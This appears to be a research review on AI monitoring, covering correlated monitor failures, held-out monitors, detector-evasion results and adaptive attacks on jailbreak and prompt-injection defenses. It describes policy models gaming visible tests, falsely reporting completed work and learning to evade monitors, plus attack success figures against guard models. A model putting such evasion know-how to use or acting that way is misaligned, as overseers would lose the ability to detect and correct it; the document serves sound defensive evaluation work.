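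In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found the same pattern with adversarial training on 36 network designs. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy against attacks built on standard models, but only 13.2% against attacks built on other adversarially trained models. The researchers suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on similar features, so an attack that disrupts those features in one network works on many others. In a picture of an ostrich, for example, their standard network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs.

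Those accuracy figures probably exaggerate the effect. Awad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255, about nine times the limit in the panda example. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026) point out that changes this large can degrade a picture for any classifier, even if the classifiers share no weakness. With a limit of 4/255, attacks built on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, although direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. The sensitive regions of robust classifiers still overlapped, while those of standard classifiers hardly did.

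Purifiers, which clean up a picture before it reaches a classifier, did much worse under the same strict budget. Wang and colleagues built attacks through a single surrogate purifier, and these succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight other purifiers and an unprotected classifier. The classifier shared by all these systems cannot fully explain this result, because attacks built through a simple averaging filter fooled one of the stronger purifiers only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the main attack. Switching at random between similar defenses may therefore protect very little.

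The evidence for monitors is indirect. Wang and colleagues expect detectors that only flag suspicious inputs to behave like ordinary classifiers, and they exclude such detectors from their claim. A monitor also starts out as an ordinary classifier. But if developers harden several monitors by the same method, the image results give some reason to think the monitors' remaining blind spots will overlap more than before.

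### What secrecy is worth

Attackers gain from using a surrogate that matches the target, so a defender might gain from hiding which kind of model it uses. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the size of this gain by treating the choice as a game. The defender picks a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker picks a surrogate of either kind. The attacker can respond to the defender's choice if it is revealed, but a defender that hides its choice can also pick at random.

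With one attack on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the defender's best open choice was a defended model, which made errors on 36.41% of the altered pictures. Secretly using an undefended model 21.5% of the time could reduce the expected error to 36.07%. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. Using a defended model instead of an undefended one had a much larger effect, cutting the error from about 86% to 29% with the same attack on CIFAR-10. The defender hid only whether the model had a defense, so hiding more might have a larger benefit.

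Secrecy makes almost no difference for a monitor in the reward, because training uses the real monitor's outputs and doesn't need a surrogate. Secrecy could matter more after deployment, when the policy model has to guess how the monitor will respond. Even then, if the monitor is a copy or close relative of the policy model, the policy model can use itself as a good surrogate. Keeping the details of a held-out monitor out of the policy model's training data seems reasonable because it takes little effort, but it seems unwise to base a safety argument on the policy model's ignorance, especially since secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing the monitor.

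### How much a second monitor adds

If two monitors each miss 10% of misconduct and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Usually their misses are not independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of joint errors as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. They measured ρ by having 15 language models judge whether statements were true, and counting how often two models accepted the same false one. For one simple type of probe, the average ρ between two models was 0.28. If monitors of misconduct had the same correlation, the formula would give:

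| Each monitor misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at ρ = 0.28 | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.5% | 58% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 71% |

Correlation matters more as monitors improve. Two monitors that each miss 1% would together miss a hundredth of what either misses alone if they were independent, but more than a quarter with this correlation.

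The probes' errors were no more independent between models than the errors in the models' written answers. When Gorbett and colleagues set the written answers to accept statements as often as the probes did, two models both accepted 13.3% of false statements through their answers and 9.1% through probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for answers.

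Using models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helped little. For one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This was partly because some of the models from other families were less accurate. Fitting the two probes on separate halves of the training data lowered the correlation by 0.043 for one type and not at all for the other. Different training data would probably help only if it covered other sorts of misconduct or labelled misconduct in other ways.

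Larger panels run into the same limit. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21 among ten language models that grade other models' outputs. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges, these ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the paper's own estimate. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about panels.

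Using more capable judges does not make them more independent of one another. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

These figures describe ordinary mistakes, but training may select for such mistakes rather than sample them at random. Suppose a developer puts two monitors in the reward and penalizes any response that either one flags. If each monitor independently misses 10% of misbehaving responses, 1% escape both, so about 7.7% of groups of eight misbehaving responses contain at least one that escapes, as in the earlier example. If the misses have a correlation of 0.28, this share rises to about 25%. Reinforcement learning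 can then make the escaping responses more common, until the correlation measured before training no longer describes the policy model's behavior.

### Monitors that read different things

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested a different kind of diversity. Twelve monitors checked payments proposed by an AI agent. Each monitor combined one of four small language models with one of three sources of evidence: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the vendor's website. Attackers tried to get fraudulent payments approved and correct ones blocked.

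Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved came through one source and fooled only the monitors that read that source. This is partly a result of the design, because a forged invoice cannot mislead a monitor that never sees it. The result for the agent's written justification is more informative. All twelve monitors read the justification, but no text placed there reliably persuaded any of them to approve a fraud. In the main test, sharing a source predicted which monitors would fail together (rank correlation 0.70), while sharing a model family predicted almost nothing (0.01).

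Zanolini therefore proposes counting sources instead of votes and approving a payment only if the monitors in favor have read at least two different sources. On new attacks, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of frauds.

The rule failed under one attack, which left only two of the twelve monitors approving correct payments. Both had read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so no rule based on these twelve monitors could both approve the correct payments and block the fraud. A simple program that compares the payment with the company's record, and that persuasive text cannot influence, solved the problem for the attacks in the test.

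A policy model writes most of what its text monitors read. By this reasoning, ten text monitors that read the same transcript count as one source of evidence, even if ten companies built them. In the earlier example of the unreadable return label, monitors that read only the transcript could all have accepted the agent's report that it had sent the label, but a monitor that opened the emailed file would have found that the label was unreadable. Hidden tests, system logs and records held by other people can also expose a false report, provided that the agent cannot edit them. Zanolini limits the claim to actions that someone can check against independent records, and a misleading argument or subtly poor research may leave no such record.

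A text monitor also uses different inputs from a probe, which is a reason to combine them. But the policy model produces both the text and the activations, so these inputs are less independent than records from separate sources. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with probes and answers with answers, so their correlations do not establish how often a text monitor and a probe would fail together.

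### Choosing a held-out monitor

Zhou and Tao's experiments show why developers need some check outside training. They trained a coding model with monitor scores in the reward, in a setting where it could pass the visible test without solving the problem. In six runs with two related monitors, the median monitor score at the end was zero, the best possible. Yet the share of responses that passed the visible test but failed hidden ones ranged from 9% to 94%. Zhou and Tao could tell the better runs from the worse ones by using the hidden tests, but not from the monitors' scores.

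A held-out monitor can serve the same purpose where no hidden test exists, but it will catch less than its accuracy on ordinary misconduct suggests. By the time training ends, the remaining misconduct may be mostly the kind that the training monitor misses. In that case, a held-out monitor that normally catches 90% would catch about 65%, and one that normally catches 99% would catch about 71% (last column of the table of joint misses). In a similar measurement by Gorbett and colleagues, the less accurate of two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

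This suggests keeping the more accurate monitor out of training and, if developers use a monitor in the reward at all, using the weaker one there. Gorbett and colleagues also found that more accurate probes were better at identifying errors shared by two weaker probes than a classifier trained for that purpose. However, a weak monitor in the reward lets the policy model get away with more misconduct from the start.

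A held-out monitor's independence from the training monitor matters as well as its accuracy. A monitor fine-tuned from the same base model on the same examples still counts as held-out, but it may fail on most of the same cases. Giving the held-out monitor different inputs seems to help most, while changing only the model family seems to help little. Developers can estimate the overlap before training by running both monitors on known misconduct and counting the cases that both miss. This estimate may be too low, because training may enlarge the overlap.

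## Why detecting attacks proved almost as hard as resisting them

Developers monitor models in the hope that misconduct is easier to recognize than to prevent. Around 2016, researchers working on image classifiers had a similar hope. Most of their attempts to make networks label altered pictures correctly had failed, so they tried to flag such pictures instead. Several of their detectors caught nearly every attack by people who didn't know about the detector, but failed against people who did. A theorem from 2022 explains part of this failure. The theorem covers few monitors of a policy model, but the practical lesson that detectors should be tested against attackers who know about them applies much more widely.

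### From correct labels to alarms

Detecting an attack seems easier than labeling the attacked input correctly, because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. An alarm is also useful without a correct label. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* that a partly autonomous system could respond to an alarm by switching off and asking a person to step in. Developers use monitors in much the same way.

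Their detector was also a close forerunner of the activation probe. They trained an image classifier, froze it and attached a small network to one of its inner layers. Then they made an altered copy of every training picture and trained the small network to use the classifier's activations to tell the copies from the originals. Unlike a probe for misconduct, this detector was trained to detect tampering, whatever the picture shows.

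Metzen and colleagues also described the obvious counterattack, in which the attacker tries to increase both networks' errors at once:

(1 − σ) · J_classifier + σ · J_detector

Here J is each network's error, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. A training reward that adds a monitor penalty to a task score has the same form.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

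Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how its developers trained it, but lacks its parameters and the exact training data, so practices on a surrogate. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all of this information.

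For one of the ten detectors, Grosse and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and added an eleventh class, "adversarial". They then retrained the network to put altered digits in that class.

| Attacker's knowledge | Outcome | Average change to the picture, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The detector caught 98.5% of attacks | Not compared |
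| Limited | 98% of attacks succeeded | 5.1 and 5.3 |
| Perfect | 100% of attacks succeeded | 2.05 and 2.26 |

The last column gives the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The defense forced an attacker with perfect knowledge to make changes only about 10% larger. The limited-knowledge attack needed bigger changes to transfer, but it also needed them against the undefended network.

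Several of the other detectors were separate from the classifier. For these, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one target. Their combined function keeps the classifier's score Zᵢ(x) for each ordinary class i and adds an extra class with the score

(1 + D(x)) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

where D(x) is the detector's raw output, positive when the detector considers the picture altered. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when D(x) is positive. An attacker can then run a standard attack on the combined function and aim for an ordinary class. If the attack succeeds, it has fooled both networks.

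The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, it caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of normal pictures. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector defeated it completely. This attack had to change pictures by about a third more than an attack on the undefended classifier, but the pictures still looked unaltered.

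Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in natural digits but which attacks happened to change. An attacker could therefore escape detection by leaving the border alone. A monitor could fail in the same way if all the misconduct in its training data shares some incidental feature.

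The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged pictures on which the resulting answers disagreed. It caught 60% of attacks when Carlini and Wagner first used their combined function against it. They then rewrote the attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this required changes about five times as large as before, though still too small to see. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked far better than it was.

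Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the order of moves explains much of the gap between attackers who know about the detector and those who don't. An attack method that ignores the detector produces a fixed distribution of pictures, so the defender can collect samples and learn to recognize them. An attack that depends on the detector's parameters changes whenever the detector does. Similarly, developers who fit a monitor to a finished policy model's misconduct have the advantage of moving second, but they lose it if they then train the policy model against that monitor.

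Newer detectors have the same weakness. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. In one CIFAR-10 test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier and detector together withstood 99% of attacks that ignored the detector, but only 21% to 23% of attacks that also tried to lower its score. Fooling both was still harder than fooling the classifier alone, because the changes that fooled the classifier mostly worked against those that lowered one of the detector's two component scores. With an adversarially trained classifier, the pair withstood about 93% of attacks that targeted both, though Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain to be tried.

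In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked four older kinds of detector, including a simple classifier that reads activations much as a probe does. Between 97% and 100% of the altered pictures got past these detectors. Their own detector, trained on attacks aimed at it, let through 51% to 57% when no pixel could change by more than 8/255. When they instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, it let through about 95% on two of three datasets.

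### A detector at distance ε yields a classifier at ε/2

These experiments leave open whether someone could build a much better detector. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, building one would be about as hard as building a much better classifier.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". It is robust at distance ε on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and if, for every altered input within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂, the classifier does the following:

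1. It runs the detector on x̂ and uses the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that input.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose that an attacker has moved a clean input x, with true label y, by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label it y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is sure to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first. But the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, limits how far x′ can be from x:

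d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within ε of x, the detector either outputs y or rejects. It accepted x′, so it output y, and the classifier is correct. This holds for every clean input on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B. A detector answers A from −1 to 1, answers B from 9 to 11 and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 8, because moving either clean input by up to 8 never reaches the other label's zone. If an attacker moves 0 to 3.5, the detector rejects the input, so the classifier searches within 4 of it, from −0.5 to 7.5. The only accepted inputs in that range have label A, so the classifier answers correctly. If the attacker moves 0 to 6, the detector still correctly rejects the input,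 but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only accepted inputs with label B and answers incorrectly. The classifier's guarantee covers moves only up to 4, half the distance the detector can handle.

The classifier is too slow to be practical for images because step 2 would require searching an enormous number of them. The theorem is useful because it shows what a claim about a detector implies.

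The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of x̂ gets a different label. If this detector accepted an input x̂ within ε of x and gave it the wrong label, there would be a contradiction at the point halfway between them, which is within ε/2 of both. The classifier would have to give that point the correct label, because it is robust around x, and also the wrong label, because otherwise the detector would have rejected x̂. However, the detector also rejects clean inputs around which the classifier is not robust. The argument also requires a halfway point to exist. One exists for pixels, but if distance is the number of words in which two texts differ, texts that differ in three words have no halfway point.

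Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message. As in the construction, detection tolerates twice as much change as correction.

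### Checking fourteen published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to audit 14 published detectors. For each, the robust accuracy that its results implied was at least

1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors)

and he compared this figure with the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, and therefore a slow classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best real classifier had 30%. An MNIST detector claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could simply turn one digit into another.

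Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and other researchers later broke many of them. The audit could have raised suspicion earlier, but passing it is weak evidence that a detector works. Yun and colleagues tested their detector against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. By the same formula, their results imply a classifier with about 76% accuracy under attack, which passes because it is just under the 79% of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison. Yet the detector, used alone, did badly against attacks designed to evade it.

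The audit assumes that unlimited computing time when classifying an image would not make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr presents this as likely but unproven. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data, and the construction adds none. Results for certified defenses fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier he cites had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

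*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a contrary theoretical result. It constructs a task on which a defender that computes more after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. The task is artificial, depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows many valid answers per input, so the result doesn't undermine the audit of image classifiers. But it does make the assumption less safe for language models, whose inputs usually have many acceptable answers.

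### Which monitors the theorem covers

The theorem assumes a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, a clean starting input that the detector handles correctly, and a true label that stays the same under every allowed change. Monitoring set-ups differ in how many of these conditions they meet.

| Set-up | Suitable distance | Clean starting input | Label survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
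| An outsider slightly alters pictures that a policy model sorts, and a monitor rejects suspicious ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, if ε is small |
| A user rewords a harmful request to get past a monitor for misuse | Only if something limits the edits | Yes, the plain request | Only if the new version asks for the same thing |
| Training shifts the activations that a probe reads for a fixed transcript | Yes, but training sets no limit for each transcript | Yes, the earlier model's activations | Yes, if the label describes the transcript |
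| The policy model produces new behavior, in training or deployment | None in general use | No | Often not |

Only the set-up in the top row meets all the conditions as it stands. Its policy model and monitor together form a classifier that can reject inputs, and by the theorem, adding the monitor should roughly double the distance at which the system is safe, and no more.

The theorem adds little for a monitor of misconduct, even where a distance exists. Such a monitor is already a classifier, with the labels "harmless" and "misconduct". If its developers add a third label, "suspicious", they can treat it as a flag, because an evasive policy model only has reason to make misconduct look harmless. The result is a two-label monitor that is just as robust against evasion as the three-label one and needs no slow search.

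The hardest condition to meet for behavior is having a suitable measure of distance. KL divergence, which is usually used to limit how far training moves a policy model, violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't exceed the total distance through a third. Suppose three successive versions of a model take some action 10%, 25% and 50% of the time. The divergence of each version from the one before is 0.09 and 0.14 nats, but the divergence of the last from the first is 0.51, more than twice the sum. Tramèr gives another example of an unsuitable measure, the size of a patch that an attacker pastes onto a picture. Two small patches in opposite corners are each small changes, but a single patch covering both is nearly as large as the picture. The length of a single continuous passage that an attacker rewrites in a text violates the inequality for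 the same reason.

A policy model also has no clean input to start from. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must alter a given input from those who can submit anything that carries a particular payload, such as working malware. A misbehaving policy model is normally the second kind, since it can choose any actions that achieve its goal.

A very small edit can also change the correct verdict. In the earlier example of the unreadable return label, one agent falsely reported that it had sent a printable one. Adding "not" to that report would make it honest. If ε allows even one changed word, no monitor can be robust around such a report, because the correct verdict changes within the allowed distance.

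### Results that need no distance

Some theoretical results don't rely on a measure of distance between inputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They proved a similar result for filters on outputs, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions and on models that Ball and colleagues built for the purpose and admit are contrived. They rule out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but leave open how well a monitor works on an ordinary one. The rough equality in difficulty between detecting and correcting is specific to classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a proof that for some generative tasks,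 detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the outputs.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) offers a more hopeful result. It shows that even when an attacker can submit any inputs, a classifier can keep both its errors and its rejections of normal inputs low, provided it may reject inputs and receives the unlabelled test inputs as a batch. An attacker who finds one error can keep repeating it, and each copy looks normal alone, but together the copies form a suspicious cluster. The method rejects regions where another classifier, equally consistent with the training data, disagrees with the first on many of the test inputs. The guarantee weakens as the classifiers become more complex, so it is probably weak for large networks. But the idea suits monitoring, because a policy model that has learned one evasion may repeat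 it across many transcripts, which developers can examine together.

The lesson of the ten-detector study is that a detector's success against attacks that ignore it is very weak evidence of how it will perform against attacks optimized to evade it. This doesn't depend on any of these theorems. In 2025, researchers tested language-model guard models, which screen inputs and outputs, against attackers who knew about them. A monitor's accuracy on misconduct collected before anyone trained against it corresponds to the 98.5% in the zero-knowledge row. Training that differentiates through a probe corresponds to perfect knowledge, and training on a monitor's scores falls between limited and perfect knowledge.

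A held-out monitor falls somewhere between the zero-knowledge and limited-knowledge cases. The more it resembles a monitor used in the reward, the closer it is to the limited-knowledge test, in which 98% of attacks succeeded.

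## How published defenses failed, and how monitors should be tested

Many published defenses besides the detectors broken in 2017 have failed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Most had done well in their designers' own tests. The same few testing errors recur, first with image classifiers and then with language models, and a developer testing a monitor could easily repeat them.

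### Defensive distillation

One of the first defenses to attract wide attention was defensive distillation. A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A network's "temperature" T is normally 1, and a higher value makes its output probabilities more even. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second at the same temperature with the first network's probabilities as labels, and then ran the second at T = 1. The success rate of a standard attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients that the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to this.

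In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also stopped a second standard attack. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reported an attack that succeeded on 96.4% of digits by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They had started by asking why the original attack failed. To give confident answers at T = 100, the second network learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. At T = 1, these scores push the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient vanishes. With two labels whose scores differ by 500, for example, the slope p(1 − p) is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner's main change to the attack was to divide the scores by 100, which in this example reduces the gap to 5 and raises the slope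 to about 0.007 without changing which label scores highest.

A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised one. The original defense had survived two attacks that weren't designed to defeat it, but failed against the first targeted attack.

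### Thirteen defenses whose designers had tried to break them

The share of defenses that their designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got past every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

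Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the thirteen defenses to survive. It gave each label its own detector, trained to reject altered pictures of anything else. In one version, the label with the highest detector score wins, and the system rejects the picture if that score is too low. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels, which doesn't guarantee that a wrong label wins. Suppose the true label scores 3 and the best wrong label scores 1. An attack that adds 5 to both raises the wrong label's score to 6, but the true label still wins with 8. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed at each wrong label in turn and tried to push its score above all the others. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this cut accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%. A similar correction cut it from 30% to 11% for a second version, which combined the detectors with an ordinary classifier.

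Another designer tested their own defense with an attack that pursued four goals at once, and the attack's code left out a standard step. A simpler attack reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without ever setting off its detector.

Tests of monitors can go wrong in the same way. A search that only minimizes the monitor's score may just find honest behavior. The tester has to search for behavior that is both still misconduct and scored below the threshold, using an objective that improves only when the search gets closer to meeting both conditions.

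### A standard test and its limits

Designing a new attack for every defense is slow, and the result depends on the designer's skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of the attacks use gradients, and one uses only the classifier's output scores. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

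AutoAttack became the basis of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The leaderboard's results are reliable partly because it excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run their own optimization on each input. No standard attack works well on all of these. For accepted entries, the leaderboard flags results that look unreliable and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

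Most text monitors would be ineligible under these rules because they take discrete inputs and use random sampling. Their developers therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack that they could run and trust. Even for eligible classifiers, a good result is only a start. The detector described earlier did well against AutoAttack but badly against attacks that targeted it.

### One minus sign

Sabre, a defense that cleans up each picture before classification, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. Its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) describes breaking four successive versions of the code, each by changing a single line. The first three changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. After each break, the designers released a modified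 version.

In the fourth version, the designers' own attack made the classifier *more* accurate. Carlini reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction might lower accuracy, so he put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size. Accuracy fell to 4%. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated a break of this kind live. The classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered pictures, 100% accurate on a sample of pictures under the designers' attack, and about 5% accurate under the same attack with the minus sign added.

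Reviewers could have noticed from the paper alone that something was wrong. It reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid gray. It also reported that some attacks improved accuracy. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a standard checklist and a screenshot from the paper.

The designers replied that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each picture, and that designing an attack against Sabre itself was outside the scope of their paper. They accepted that a successful change must exist at such a large budget, but said no attack was guaranteed to find it. That is true, but it weakens their argument, because a defense that relies on nobody finding the errors fails once somebody finds one. Carlini answered that if resisting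 a fixed list of attacks were enough, hundreds of papers would already have succeeded.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Research on protecting language models mostly went back to fixed tests. It deals with two main threats. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. Many designers tested their defenses on collections of known attacks, or ran generic attack programs with little computing power.

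Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve such defenses with attacks fitted to each one. They developed the attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and human testers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
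|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Guard models that screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
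| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The defenses did much better on fixed tests. On a standard collection of attacks, MetaSecAlign let through 2%, and the first two defenses in the table let through as few as 1%.

The guard models most resemble monitors, because they are separate classifiers that flag unsafe text. The automated search received each guard's flag and confidence score, which is roughly the information a training run gets when a monitor's score is part of the reward. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the guard and made the underlying model carry out the attacker's task. Three of the four guards are small language models fine-tuned for the purpose, and Google does not publish the design of the fourth, Model Armor. A large model that reasons about what it reads should be harder to fool, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to one.

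The reinforcement-learning attack resembles the training of a policy model even more closely. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO, the method described earlier, and rewarded it for getting past the defense. Against Data Sentinel, the model scored poorly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and improved rapidly. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defense worked. The same could happen when unflagged misconduct is rare early in a policy model's training.

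People did better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of defenses and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants, who weren't told which defenses they faced, collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one program with the best of several hundred people, but it still suggests that automated tests can miss evasions that a capable reasoner would find. A training run is more like the automated search, but a deployed policy model that tries to get past its monitor may be more like the people.

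### Automating the attacker

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needed its own analysis. That conclusion is now at least partly out of date, although in early 2025 the best AI agent that Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested broke only 21% of real defenses for image classifiers. Another of their agents broke 75% of versions simplified for teaching.

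*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that improve the attack methods themselves, starting with more than 30 published methods and repeatedly proposing, running and revising new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that is much closer to a modern text monitor than the small guards are because it reasons about whether a message is safe. The agents' best method got past it 80% of the time on 40 harmful requests they had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Against a large version of MetaSecAlign, methods the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned alternative.

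These attacks require full access to the target's parameters, so they measure the worst case rather than what a policy model would find from scores alone. The agents mostly recombined known methods and did much worse without the published collection to start from. *Claudini* nonetheless argues that surviving this kind of automated research should be the minimum for any claim of robustness. Monitor developers can apply this standard because they already have full access to their own monitor and to capable agents.

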